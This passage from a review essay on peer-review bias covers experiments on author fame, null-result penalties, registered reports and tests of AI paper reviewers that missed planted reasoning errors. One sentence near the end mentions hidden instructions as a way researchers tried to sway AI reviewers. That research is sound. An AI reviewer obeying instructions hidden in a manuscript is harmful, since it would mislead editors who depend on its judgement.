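Godlee's experiment at the *BMJ* agrees with Okike and colleagues' on error counts but found the opposite effect on verdicts. Reviewers who could not see the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who could, but were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, 95% CI 0.3 to 1.0), so the names counted against that paper. An obvious explanation is that Okike and colleagues picked famous authors, while Godlee and colleagues used whoever had written the article. A larger experiment in finance, by Huber and colleagues (2022), supports this. Boudreau reports that 58.8% of reviewers recommended acceptance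 or minor revision when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on a paper, compared with 23.6% when they saw no name and 9.9% when they saw the name of the laureate's little-known co-author.

An older Scandinavian experiment did find a difference in how often reviewers missed errors. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that a team had sent reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. Reviewers thought the English version was stronger, and they missed more of the errors planted in it. English may have made the paper look more important. It may also have made the paper harder to read, which could cause even unbiased reviewers to miss errors.

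### Evidence for a small effect or none

If reviewers prefer positive results as strongly as Emerson's trial suggests, we would expect journals to publish a larger share of the positive studies they receive than of the negative ones. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002), Olson and colleagues looked for this difference at *JAMA*. They followed 745 manuscripts submitted between 1996 and 1999 that compared a treatment with a control. They counted a result as positive if the main outcome showed a statistically significant difference. *JAMA* published 78 of the 383 positive studies (20.4%) and 51 of the 341 negative ones (15.0%).

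After adjusting for the studies' characteristics and quality, Olson and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. To see what this means, take the 15% publication rate for negative studies as the starting point. An odds ratio of 1.30 would put the rate for comparable positive studies at about 19%, and the interval runs from about 13% to 26%. The data are therefore consistent with no bias and also with a bias that matters a good deal to authors. They are not consistent with anything like the effect on reviewers' recommendations in Emerson's trial, where the odds ratio works out at about 9. (That figure is very imprecise, because it depends on just three unfavourable reviews of the positive version.)

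But the two studies measured different things. Emerson and colleagues counted individual reviewers' recommendations, while Olson and colleagues counted the final decisions of a journal whose editors reject most papers and can overrule reviewers on the rest. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, a similar study of drug trials submitted to eight journals, acknowledges that it too covered the whole editorial process and did not isolate the reviewers. Editors who know about the preference for positive results may correct for it. If so, Olson's finding reflects well on *JAMA* but doesn't contradict Emerson's.

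Elson, Huff and Utz tested reviewers directly and found a smaller preference. As organisers of a psychology conference in 2015, they added a made-up abstract to the real submissions. Its main result was statistically significant in some copies and not in others, and the study was presented as either original or a replication. They explain in *Metascience on Peer Review* (Elson, Huff and Utz, 2020) that they did this partly to show that such experiments are feasible.

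Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who had been the conference's keynote speaker, reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored the version with significant results about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039). Whether the study was original made no difference. Elson and colleagues called the preference for significant results a small bias and thought it probably had little effect on which submissions the conference accepted. But the estimate is imprecise, since a one-point difference with that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about two points.

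The conference experiment may have understated the usual bias. Its organisers favoured open science, a movement that has campaigned against the neglect of null results, so the reviewers may have been unusually alert to the problem. It may also have overstated the bias, because the abstracts were limited to 300 words and reviewers with so little information about the methods may have relied on the result more than they would have with a full paper. The experiment had no planted errors, so it couldn't test whether reviewers checked significant results less carefully, and no comparable study contradicts Emerson's trial on that question.

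### How fabricated papers differ from real submissions

The main advantage of a fabricated paper is that researchers can randomly assign reviewers a positive or negative version. The positive and negative studies submitted to *JAMA* were different studies by different people. Researchers are less likely to submit negative results, and may send them to a leading journal only when the study is especially strong. In that case fair editors would publish a larger share of the negative submissions than the positive ones, and equal rates would hide a bias. Olson and colleagues adjusted for study quality, but only for the aspects they had recorded.

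One problem with fabricated papers is that reviewers may behave differently if they know about the experiment, as *The present and future of peer review* cautions. The reviewers in the *Annals* experiment and in Emerson's trial all knew that a test was coming at some point. This knowledge probably made them more careful, which makes their low detection rates more worrying. Godlee and colleagues checked for this effect by including reviewers who did not know they were in a study, and these reviewers found about as many weaknesses as the others.

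Experimenters may also use less suitable reviewers than an editor would, because they need hundreds of reviews of one paper rather than two or three. Baxt and colleagues sent their migraine trial to every available reviewer at the journal, including many whom an editor would never have chosen for it. Better-matched reviewers might have found more errors. Experimenters also decide how many errors to plant, and few real papers have as many as the 23 in this one.

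Peer reviewers missed most of the reporting faults that Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019, *BMC Medicine*) examined in 119 real manuscripts reporting randomised trials. Nobody had planted these faults. Two experts assessed each manuscript for eight items that a trial report should describe fully, and for whether the authors had switched their primary outcome, the measure by which they had originally planned to judge the treatment. The journals' usual reviewers caught 20% of the incompletely reported items and 11% of the switched outcomes.

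Chauvin and colleagues also gave each manuscript to an early-career researcher who had never reviewed a trial before. After a short online course, and with a tool that took them through the nine points one by one, these novices caught 86% of the incomplete items and 61% of the switched outcomes. They also raised more false alarms than the usual reviewers, wrongly flagging 39% of the adequately reported items (against 23%) and alleging a switched outcome in 23% of the manuscripts that had none (against 2%). Still, the novices classified more of the nine points correctly, with an average of 6.4 against 5.0. Experienced reviewers may therefore be able to find much of what they miss if someone asks them to look for it.

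## Economists judging null results, and when expectations are a fair guide

Emerson's trial cannot separate a preference for positive results from a preference for expected ones. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues came closer to separating them in *The Null Result Penalty* (2022; final version in *The Economic Journal*, 2024). They asked economists to judge short descriptions of studies, and independently varied whether each study found an effect and what experts had predicted. Their experiment also raises the question of whether a reviewer who trusts a study less because of its result is making a mistake, which applies to all the earlier experiments too.

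### The null result penalty

In April and May 2022, Chopra and colleagues invited 14,087 researchers at leading economics departments to take a ten-minute online survey, and 480 completed it. Each judged four of five study descriptions, all loosely based on real papers. One described a trial in Texas in which half of 1,188 students, mostly from poor families, received $8,000 towards college. In one version, the money raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points over the 17% among those who received nothing. In the other, it raised the share by only 1.1 points, a null result, meaning an estimate too close to zero to rule out chance.

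Both versions had the same sample size and the same standard error of 2.9 points, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate. A computer chose the version separately for each respondent and each description. To disguise the purpose of the survey, Chopra and colleagues also varied whether the researchers were professors or PhD students and how highly ranked their university was.

The table shows how much lower the economists rated a study when it had a null result. The effects in every row but the first are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average.

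| Judgement | Effect of a null result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication | −14.1 percentage points | −16.2 to −11.9 |
| Quality | −0.37 | −0.50 to −0.25 |
| Quality, as other researchers would rate it | −0.46 | −0.58 to −0.34 |
| Importance | −0.33 | −0.43 to −0.22 |
| Importance, as other researchers would rate it | −0.42 | −0.53 to −0.31 |
| Statistical precision (separate sample) | −1.27 | −1.55 to −0.98 |

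The first row shows forecasts of whether a named journal would publish the study. A null result cut the forecast chance of publication from about 56% to 42%, but an economist with no prejudice against null results could have made the same forecast if they believed editors were prejudiced. The quality ratings are more revealing because they are the respondents' own opinions.

Lower importance ratings for null results are fairly easy to defend. The 95% confidence interval for the null version of the Texas trial runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points, which includes a gain as large as the one in the positive version. The positive version therefore gives a clearer answer about whether the grants work. But that is no reason to think the researchers ran the trial less well in the null version.

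Another 95 PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results as much less precisely estimated, although the standard errors were identical. Chopra and colleagues take this as a sign of faulty statistical reasoning, but some respondents may have judged precision relative to the size of the estimate. A standard error of 2.9 points is less than half of an estimate of 6.6 but more than twice an estimate of 1.1.

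The penalties also depended on how the survey presented uncertainty. Some respondents saw the standard error and others saw a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Showing the p-value increased the quality penalty by 0.34 standard deviations (p = 0.005). If about half the respondents saw each format, the penalty was roughly 0.2 standard deviations with the standard error and 0.55 with the p-value. The publication penalty was also 3.7 percentage points larger with the p-value, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

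Only 3.4% of the people invited took part, and they may not be typical of economists. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, so experience did not seem to reduce it, though only 67 respondents are known to have edited a journal. The respondents also had no paper to read and no planted errors to find. The experiment therefore measures a conclusion effect and cannot show whether economists check null results more closely.

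### What an expert forecast changed

A third of the descriptions included no forecast, a third included a forecast of a large effect, and a third included a forecast of an effect close to zero. For the Texas trial, 24 experts had supposedly predicted an average gain of 5.7 points in one version and 0.2 points in the other. The forecast changes which conclusion a reader should expect but doesn't change the study itself.

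When experts had predicted a large effect, a null result lowered the judged chance of publication by 6.3 percentage points more than when no forecast was given (95% CI 1.1 to 11.4). A forecast close to zero did not reduce the penalty, which was 1.9 points larger than with no forecast, a difference well within the range of chance. The effects of the two forecasts differed by about 4.4 points (p = 0.073), so the evidence that it mattered whether the forecast was high or low is weaker than the 6.3-point figure suggests.

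Chopra and colleagues used these results to test one respectable explanation of the penalty, that journals wanting to influence policy have reason to favour surprising findings because these change more minds. If economists thought journals worked this way, they should have expected an unpredicted null result to do better than a predicted one, but they expected it to do worse.

The forecast of a large effect had no clear influence on judged quality. The estimate was a further drop of 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.41 to a rise of 0.24. That range includes a drop as large as the whole average quality penalty. An analysis that didn't adjust for some respondents being more generous than others gave a drop of 0.27, which was also not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't settle whether an unexpected result makes economists think worse of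 a study or only makes them think that journals will reject it.

### Parapsychologists and sceptics

A forecast gives reviewers other people's expectations. In 1993, J. J. Koehler tested two groups of scientists who presumably held opposite expectations of their own. He got their addresses from organisations of parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic abilities, and organisations of sceptics. He sent each person a report of an invented ganzfeld experiment, a type of experiment in which one person tries to send an image to another by telepathy.

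*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes the study. Koehler varied both the result and the quality of the experiment, for example how well the sender and receiver were separated and whether the judges were blind to the right answer. He sent reports to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Replies came from about 74 parapsychologists and about 39 sceptics, who rated the experiment on seven-point scales and added comments.

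Both groups gave better ratings to studies that agreed with their beliefs. A general preference for positive results might explain Mahoney's findings but not Koehler's, because the sceptics preferred the study that found nothing. The sceptics also appeared more swayed by the result than the parapsychologists, but the difference was borderline (p < 0.10), and only about ten of the 39 sceptics read each of the four versions.

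The written comments did not match the ratings. Most were critical, and well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than badly designed ones. The parapsychologists criticised both kinds equally, while the sceptics criticised the well-designed experiments less. A reviewer's list of objections may therefore be a poor guide to a study's quality, even when the reviewer is an expert.

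*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes another experiment by Koehler, who instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in participants and then showed them studies of low or high quality. Participants rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially when those beliefs were strong. Because Koehler supplied the beliefs, the effect is harder to attribute to the kind of person who becomes a sceptic or a parapsychologist.

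MacCoun cites Koehler for a defence of some such influence, based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. People with different prior beliefs may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same study, provided they assess the strength of its evidence soundly and combine it consistently with those beliefs.

### How a result can be evidence about a study

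Expectations can be a fair guide because reviewers cannot see everything about a study. A thermometer that reads 45°C in a healthy person's mouth is probably broken, and we can judge that without opening it. Similarly, a study that contradicts a well-supported hypothesis is more likely to have a hidden fault than one that agrees with it.

Chopra and colleagues set out a model of this reasoning. Suppose, for example, that 70% of studies are sound, and that sound studies report the truth 90% of the time and unsound ones only half the time. Suppose also that a reviewer is 90% confident in the hypothesis before seeing the result. Out of 1,000 such studies, we would expect the following.

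| Type of study | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, hypothesis true | 567 | 63 |
| Sound, hypothesis false | 7 | 63 |
| Unsound, hypothesis true | 135 | 135 |
| Unsound, hypothesis false | 15 | 15 |
| All studies | 724 | 276 |

Of the 724 studies with positive results, 574 (79%) are sound, compared with 126 (46%) of the 276 with negative results. A reviewer who knows only the result should therefore trust a study with a positive result considerably more, and doing so doesn't require any dislike of negative results.

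The gap depends on the reviewer's prior belief. With even odds on the hypothesis, a study is 70% likely to be sound whatever it finds. For a reviewer who gives the hypothesis only a 10% chance, the same two percentages are swapped, and the negative study deserves more trust. Koehler's sceptics and parapsychologists could both have been reasoning correctly when they disagreed about which experiment was better, as long as they were judging aspects of the experiments that the report did not describe.

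Reviewers also have a reason to distrust null results that does not depend on what they expect. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, point out that more kinds of fault can produce a false null result than a false positive one. A biased sample can produce either, but having too few participants or measuring carelessly will mostly hide real effects. Suppose unsound studies return a negative result 80% of the time instead of half. Then even a reviewer with no opinion on the hypothesis should consider a positive study 85% likely to be sound and a negative one 59% likely.

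This can justify only part of what the economists did. They knew the sample size and could see from the standard error or p-value how noisy the estimate was, so they had less reason than usual to suspect a small or noisy study. Their response to expert forecasts also fits the Bayesian explanation badly. If they marked down null results because they expected an effect, hearing that experts expected none should have made them more lenient, but it did not. They also did not penalise null results much more when the researchers were students or came from lower-ranked universities, although one might expect more doubt about the hidden quality of those studies. These comparisons are imprecise, but none favours the Bayesian explanation.

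### Why a visible flaw has to count either way

The calculation applies to faults that the reviewer cannot see. Suppose the tutoring paper states on its fourth page that the analysis left out every pupil who dropped out. A reviewer who reads that page doesn't need to guess from the result whether the researchers handled dropouts properly. In the model of Chopra and colleagues, the result changes a reader's opinion only of a study's unobserved qualities.

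A reviewer who sees a flaw should still combine it with their earlier opinion of the study. Suppose 60% of unsound studies and 10% of sound ones mishandle dropouts in this way, whatever their results. The reviewer should then lower the probability that the positive study is sound from 79% to 39%, and that the negative study is sound from 46% to 12%. The reviewer may still trust the positive study more, but the flaw is equally strong evidence against both, because it divides the odds of soundness by six in each case. MacCoun similarly argues that demanding more proof for one side than the other may justify a different verdict, but not a different judgment of how strong the same evidence is.

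Verdicts can differ fairly because a reviewer has to turn a probability into a yes or no. MacCoun sets the threshold by dividing the harm of a wrong acceptance by the combined harm of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection. If accepting an unsound study is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the reviewer should accept only studies that are at least 75% likely to be sound. With no visible flaw, the positive study is 79% likely to be sound and passes, while the negative one is 46% likely and fails. A gap in recommendations like the one in Emerson's trial could in principle arise this way. But the rule doesn't explain why reviewers found half as many of the same planted errors in the positive version.

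A busy reviewer might defend checking negative studies more closely. If 54% of them are unsound, compared with only 21% of positive ones, an hour spent on a negative study is more likely to turn up a fault. People do seem to divide their effort this way. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and searched harder for ways to refute them.

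This rule is sensible for one reviewer with one free hour, but it works badly as a journal's policy. The table contains 150 unsound studies with positive results and 150 with negative results, so a journal that accepts positive results without checking them misses half of the unsound studies it receives. Once those studies appear in print, later reviewers may take them as grounds for even more confidence in the hypothesis.

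Reviewers can also go wrong by using their belief to dismiss a study and then not revising the belief. In the example, a negative result should lower confidence in the hypothesis from 90% to 72%, even after allowing for the greater chance that the study is unsound. A positive result should raise it to 97%. MacCoun describes a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly, and both said afterwards that their views had become more extreme. Lord and colleagues objected less to the uneven ratings than to people using the evidence to strengthen the belief that had shaped their reading of it. Later experiments often reproduced the uneven ratings but found only weak evidence that views became more extreme.

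### Accepting papers before the results are known

A journal can prevent a result from influencing its decision by accepting or rejecting a submission before seeing the result. In this process, called results-free review, authors submit either a finished paper with the results removed or a detailed plan for a study they have not yet done. Mahoney's referees who saw no results were about as willing to recommend the paper as those who saw results they welcomed.

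The best-known version is the registered report, which Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date to proposals made in 2012. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* describe two stages. Reviewers first assess the question, the methods and the planned analysis, and the journal rejects the plan or accepts it in principle. The researchers then carry out the study exactly as agreed and submit the complete paper with their raw data. The journal publishes it whatever the result, provided it passes quality checks and the researchers interpret the findings sensibly. More than 220 journals have adopted the format, according to *Pre-Results Review Services and Resources*, a guide from the research-transparency initiative BITSS.

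Findley and colleagues tried results-free review for a special issue of the journal *Comparative Political Studies*. The editors sent ten of the 19 submissions to reviewers and accepted three. They saw no results until they had made their decisions. They report that reviewers focused on the theory and the importance of the question, and that the journal's regular editors thought the reviews were better than average. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that hiding the results caused this. Reviewers and authors also found it very hard to agree in advance on what a null result would mean.

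Negative results are far more common in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Fairer reviewing may not explain all of that gap. Authors of ordinary papers may leave negative results unpublished, or try different analyses until one gives a positive result, and registered reports discourage both. Authors may also choose registered reports for questions whose answers are unusually uncertain. Journal of Consumer Research's *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) encourage this by requiring a convincing case that the paper will be worth publishing whatever the results.

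Preregistering a study does not seem to be enough by itself. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies. A journal can still reject a preregistered paper after seeing its results. The contrast with Scheel's figures suggests that having journals decide before they see the results matters, although the two comparisons involved different papers and authors.

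Some evidence also suggests that registered reports are better research. The Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence That Registered Reports Are Associated with Greater Research Rigor* summarises a comparison by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, who matched registered reports with ordinary papers by the same lead authors or from the same journals at around the same time. Soderberg called the result preliminary and weaker evidence than a randomised trial could provide.

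Randomised trials have been slower to arrive. Grant reported in *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts* that the journal *BMC Psychology* was launching the first one, in which reviewers would not see the results or discussion until the end of the process. In *The Registered Revisions Project*, the Center for Open Science invites journals to run their own randomised trials of changes to peer review and will combine the findings. For now, the case for hiding results from reviewers rests mainly on comparisons between papers that may have differed from the start.

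### What reviewers cannot check without the results

Hiding the result also hides some of the evidence. Mahoney's referees who received no results tables could find only one of the two contradictions in his manuscript. A reviewer who sees only a study's plan can object to a badly chosen control group but cannot catch a miscalculated average, a table that disagrees with the text or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

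Someone therefore has to check the finished paper as well. In a registered report, reviewers do this at the second stage, when they know the result and may again be more critical if it is unwelcome. They can no longer reject the paper for being negative, but they still judge whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the findings sensibly. Comparing the paper with the plan should make a switched outcome easier to spot, though Findley and colleagues warn that this works only if reviewers take the trouble to do it. Obels, Lakens and Coles (2020), in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, also tried to recompute the main results of published registered reports from the authors' data and code, a check that is possible only once the data exist.

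An editor could get some of the benefit with an ordinary paper by asking reviewers to assess the methods in writing before they see the results, and a developer could do the same with an AI judge. Reviewers would then see the rest of the evidence, and the editor could check whether the results changed their opinion of the methods.

Reviewers still have expectations about the question when the results are hidden. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) assumes that scientists value work that changes their beliefs. Reviewers who have the results can see how far their beliefs have moved, while reviewers of a plan have to guess how far they will move. Someone who is 99% sure of a hypothesis will expect almost any test of it to be a waste of time. In the example above, even a negative result would lower that person's confidence only to about 97%. Review before the results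 may therefore favour safe questions, and the Journal of Consumer Research advises against using its format for speculative ones.

Hiding results from reviewers also offers little protection against invented data. A 2014 study by LaCour and Green reported that conversations with gay canvassers had a large and lasting effect on support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it over alleged fraud, including in the data collection. Findley and colleagues think that reviewers who had not seen the striking result might have looked harder at the plan for collecting the data, but they call this speculative and doubt that any system of review can eliminate fraud. The allegation that the data were fabricated came from other researchers who tried to replicate the study.

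## Research papers with broken reasoning given to AI reviewers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI reviewers on errors that a careful reader can find from the paper alone, without knowing how researchers run trials. They altered published papers on AI and language processing so that the claims no longer followed from the results, then compared the AI reviews of the altered and original versions. None of the 12 review systems reacted significantly more to the broken reasoning than to harmless changes of wording.

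### A paper as a chain of support

Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the authors draw conclusions from the results, and the findings sum up those conclusions as the paper's contribution to knowledge. In the tutoring paper, the method might be to assign pupils to tutoring at random and test all the pupils in mathematics a year later. One result is that the tutored pupils scored four points higher. The authors conclude that tutoring raised mathematics scores in these schools, and their finding is that tutoring of this kind works.

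Dycke and Gurevych consider a finding sound if and only if every conclusion behind it is sound and the conclusions together support it. A conclusion is sound if and only if every result behind it is sound and the results together support it. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. They also assume that none of these conclusions or results is superfluous, so a break anywhere in the chain makes the finding unsound.

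Dycke and Gurevych left the methods unchanged, because judging a method takes knowledge of the field, and put errors in the reasoning that builds on the methods. In earlier studies, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had found around 40% of errors. They suspect that many of those errors tested recall more than reasoning, since a model can spot a mistake in a famous formula just by remembering the formula.

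### Three damaging edits and four neutral ones

GPT-4o-mini also made the damaging edits. It first extracted the chain from each paper, then broke a link behind the most important finding and carried the change through the text, tables and captions. The edits came in three types:

- A finding edit makes the finding say more than the conclusions support, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. One paper reported that a system called Spoken-LLM beat text-only systems and earlier speech models. In the edited version, it beat all existing models.
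- A conclusion edit adds a result that no experiment produced. The authors of another paper had reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, and the edit added "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- A result edit weakens or negates a result but leaves the conclusion standing. In a paper on whether ChatGPT can assess personality, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807 in the table.

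The papers were 133 empirical studies that four leading conferences accepted between 2023 and 2025. They yielded 391 damaged versions, nearly three per paper.

Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with neutral edits. These edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end. The neutral edits changed slightly more text than the damaging ones, so a system that responded only to the amount of change would have reacted more to the neutral versions.

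### Measuring a reaction

Most of the 12 systems were ordinary language models with a reviewing prompt, either a generic one or one that included the conference's guidelines. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two from DeepSeek. TreeReviewer had several copies of a model examine different aspects of the paper and discuss them. Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer used models that their developers had trained on peer reviews.

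Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an edited paper with the same system's review of the original, measuring changes in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A good reviewer of a damaged paper should comment more on soundness, praise less and give a lower score. They did not check whether the review mentioned the planted error, arguing that a reviewer has many things to weigh and cannot list every fault.

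To check whether these measures would detect a proper reaction, they then built an artificial reviewer, the "oracle", that was given the information about which papers were damaged. For each version of a paper, the oracle paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original. If the version was damaged, it also added a comment about the planted error and lowered the score by a random amount.

To rank the systems, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

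z = |average change under damaging edits − average change under neutral edits| ÷ standard deviation of the changes under neutral edits

for each measure, and averaged the three values. A z of 1 would mean that damage moved the reviews, on average, by as much as a typical neutral edit scatters them. The table gives z for the oracle and seven of the 12 systems, with p-values corrected for multiple testing.

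| Reviewer | z | p, soundness comments | p, positive statements | p, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.70 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1, generic prompt | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4, generic prompt | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-14B, generic prompt | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
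| TreeReviewer | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Before the correction, two of the 36 comparisons for real systems had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce if no system had reacted.

### The ranking is mostly noise

Because z ignores the direction of the gap, chance alone puts it above zero even for a system unaffected by the damage. With 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions, such a system would have a z of about 0.05, if we treat the versions as independent and equally variable. The 12 real systems average 0.057. Reviewer2's uncorrected p-values range from 0.15 to 0.64, so its apparent difference from the other systems is not statistically significant.

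The differences between the systems are too small to support the conclusions Dycke and Gurevych draw from their ranking, such as that generic prompts work better than prompts with reviewing guidelines.

The gap between 1.70 and 0.13 also exaggerates how far the real systems fell short. The oracle kept paraphrasing one fixed review, so its reviews hardly changed under neutral edits, and z divides by that small spread. A real system that added the same comment and deducted the same number of points would have a lower z because its reviews vary more. With five times the oracle's spread, its z would be 0.34.

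The real reviews did vary a great deal. Dycke and Gurevych matched the statements in reviews of original papers with those in reviews of neutral versions, and calculated the shared statements as a fraction of all distinct statements in the two reviews. The result ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. If each review made ten statements, DeepReviewer's two reviews would share about four and GPT-4o-mini's about seven. The matching was automatic and only 78% accurate, so these figures are rough. DeepReviewer also ran with some randomness, so its reviews would have differed even if it had reviewed the same text twice. But GPT-4o-mini ran at the setting that minimises randomness, and it still replaced about a quarter of its statements after changes as trivial as British spelling.

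### What the averages could hide

The non-significant result is good evidence that the systems did not often detect the errors and lower the papers' scores for them, but they may have done so occasionally. Suppose a system detects the damage in one paper in ten and lowers the score each time by one standard deviation of its ordinary variation. The average score then falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, which an experiment of this size would miss more often than not. If the system detected the damage in three papers in ten and lowered their scores by the same amount, the experiment would almost certainly pick up the effect.

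Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, directly counted the errors that AI reviewers caught and found a similar result. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, left the contradicting evidence in place, and counted an error as caught only if the review identified both its location and its nature. Two open-weight models of roughly the same generation as those of Dycke and Gurevych, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors. Neither noticed any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy gets worse with depth in a paper whose tables show it improving. Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised the overall rate to 22.2%, so part of the problem was that an ordinary reviewing prompt did not lead the models to check.

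Human reviewers might not have done much better. The surgeons in Emerson's study reported 17% of the planted errors in the version they treated more strictly, and a similar group could also have shown no significant reaction in this design. Dycke and Gurevych's title describes the AI systems fairly, but they had no human reviewers for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have caught the same edits.

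The edits were small. A typical damaged version had two or three altered passages, and some of the changes resembled flaws that reviewers in this field see all the time. For example, many authors say that their system beats all existing models when they have tested it against only a few. A reviewer could notice this, ask for softer wording and leave the score unchanged.

The three postgraduate researchers in the field who checked a sample of the edits also found it hard to say which ones did harm. They judged 90% of 92 damaged versions less sound than the originals, but most of these versions had only one judge. On the 25 used to measure agreement, they scored 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two possible answers, this means that any two of them agreed 60% of the time. If all three judged all 25, they split two to one on about 15. Harmless edits would dilute a real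 effect, but if a third of the edits did no harm, two-thirds of the effect would remain, so dilution on that scale couldn't make a strong reaction disappear.

Alternatively, two opposite reactions may have cancelled out. Finding edits and conclusion edits both make the paper sound more impressive. A reviewer that checks the claim should lower the score, while one that believes it may raise the score, so the average change could be close to zero. There is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini rewards such claims. In a bachelor's thesis, *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) added plausible numbers to abstracts that had none, and the model's scores rose by 1.6 points out of 100. Removing numbers from other abstracts lowered its scores by 2.0 points. The invented "7%" in the edited mathematics paper is the same kind of addition.

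Only the result edits come close to measuring an evidence effect, as that term is used for the human experiments, because they damage the evidence and keep the conclusion. The other two types change the conclusion and leave the evidence as it was. Dycke and Gurevych pooled all three types in their main test, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer that doesn't react to the edits from one that reacts in opposite directions to different types.

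The count of soundness comments can similarly miss an error that the reviewer found. The oracle always added a comment to an existing review. But a real system that tends to list five weaknesses may replace one of them with the planted error, and the count would stay the same.

However, the scores were also insensitive to differences much larger than these small edits. Alharbi's two models, reading only the text, gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected (average human score 3.4), to borderline papers (5.4) and to clear accepts (6.8). Models that score the worst and best submissions almost the same are unlikely to lower a score because of one unsupported sentence.

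### Newer models and larger flaws

Dycke and Gurevych collected their reviews between May and July 2025 with models that are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. Their result may not describe current systems, because in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) a reviewer built on GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors.

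They also argue that a system unaffected by faulty reasoning in their controlled setting will fail on real papers too. That does not follow if real papers contain larger flaws. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models research proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and asked whether the plan was sound. When they rewrote 100 sound proposals to use experiments that plainly could not test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. GPT-5.4 was clearly responding to the reasoning, but both the model and the size of the flaw differ from the 2025 experiment, so we can't say which explains the different result.

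GPT-5.4 did much worse on real researchers' mistakes. Ho and colleagues also used proposals from conference submissions that reviewers had given low marks for soundness. GPT-5.4 approved 35% of these, and the average across 12 models was 74%. The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, which may have revealed faults that the proposals didn't show. So Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the papers, and the models still approved 65% of those that the researchers considered unsound.

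Stricter instructions mostly made the models more reluctant to approve any proposal, sound or unsound. When Ho and colleagues told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, the average rate of wrong approvals fell from 74% to 20%, but the share of sound proposals they recognised also fell, from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it would have had a perfect detection rate in a test that included only flawed ones.

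### No one has yet reversed the results

All of these experiments test whether AI reviewers notice bad reasoning. To test whether reviewers are more lenient when a conclusion is welcome, an experimenter would have to change the result throughout the paper, as Mahoney and Emerson did. Alharbi's reversed trends do not test this because they contradict the rest of the paper, which makes them errors.

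No such experiment on AI reviewers appears to have been published as of early December 2026. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) lists the features other researchers have varied to test whether they sway AI reviewers. The list includes hidden instructions, the authors' institutions and whether a person or a model wrote the text, but not the direction of the results. So we don't know whether AI reviewers mark down null results, as the economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues did.

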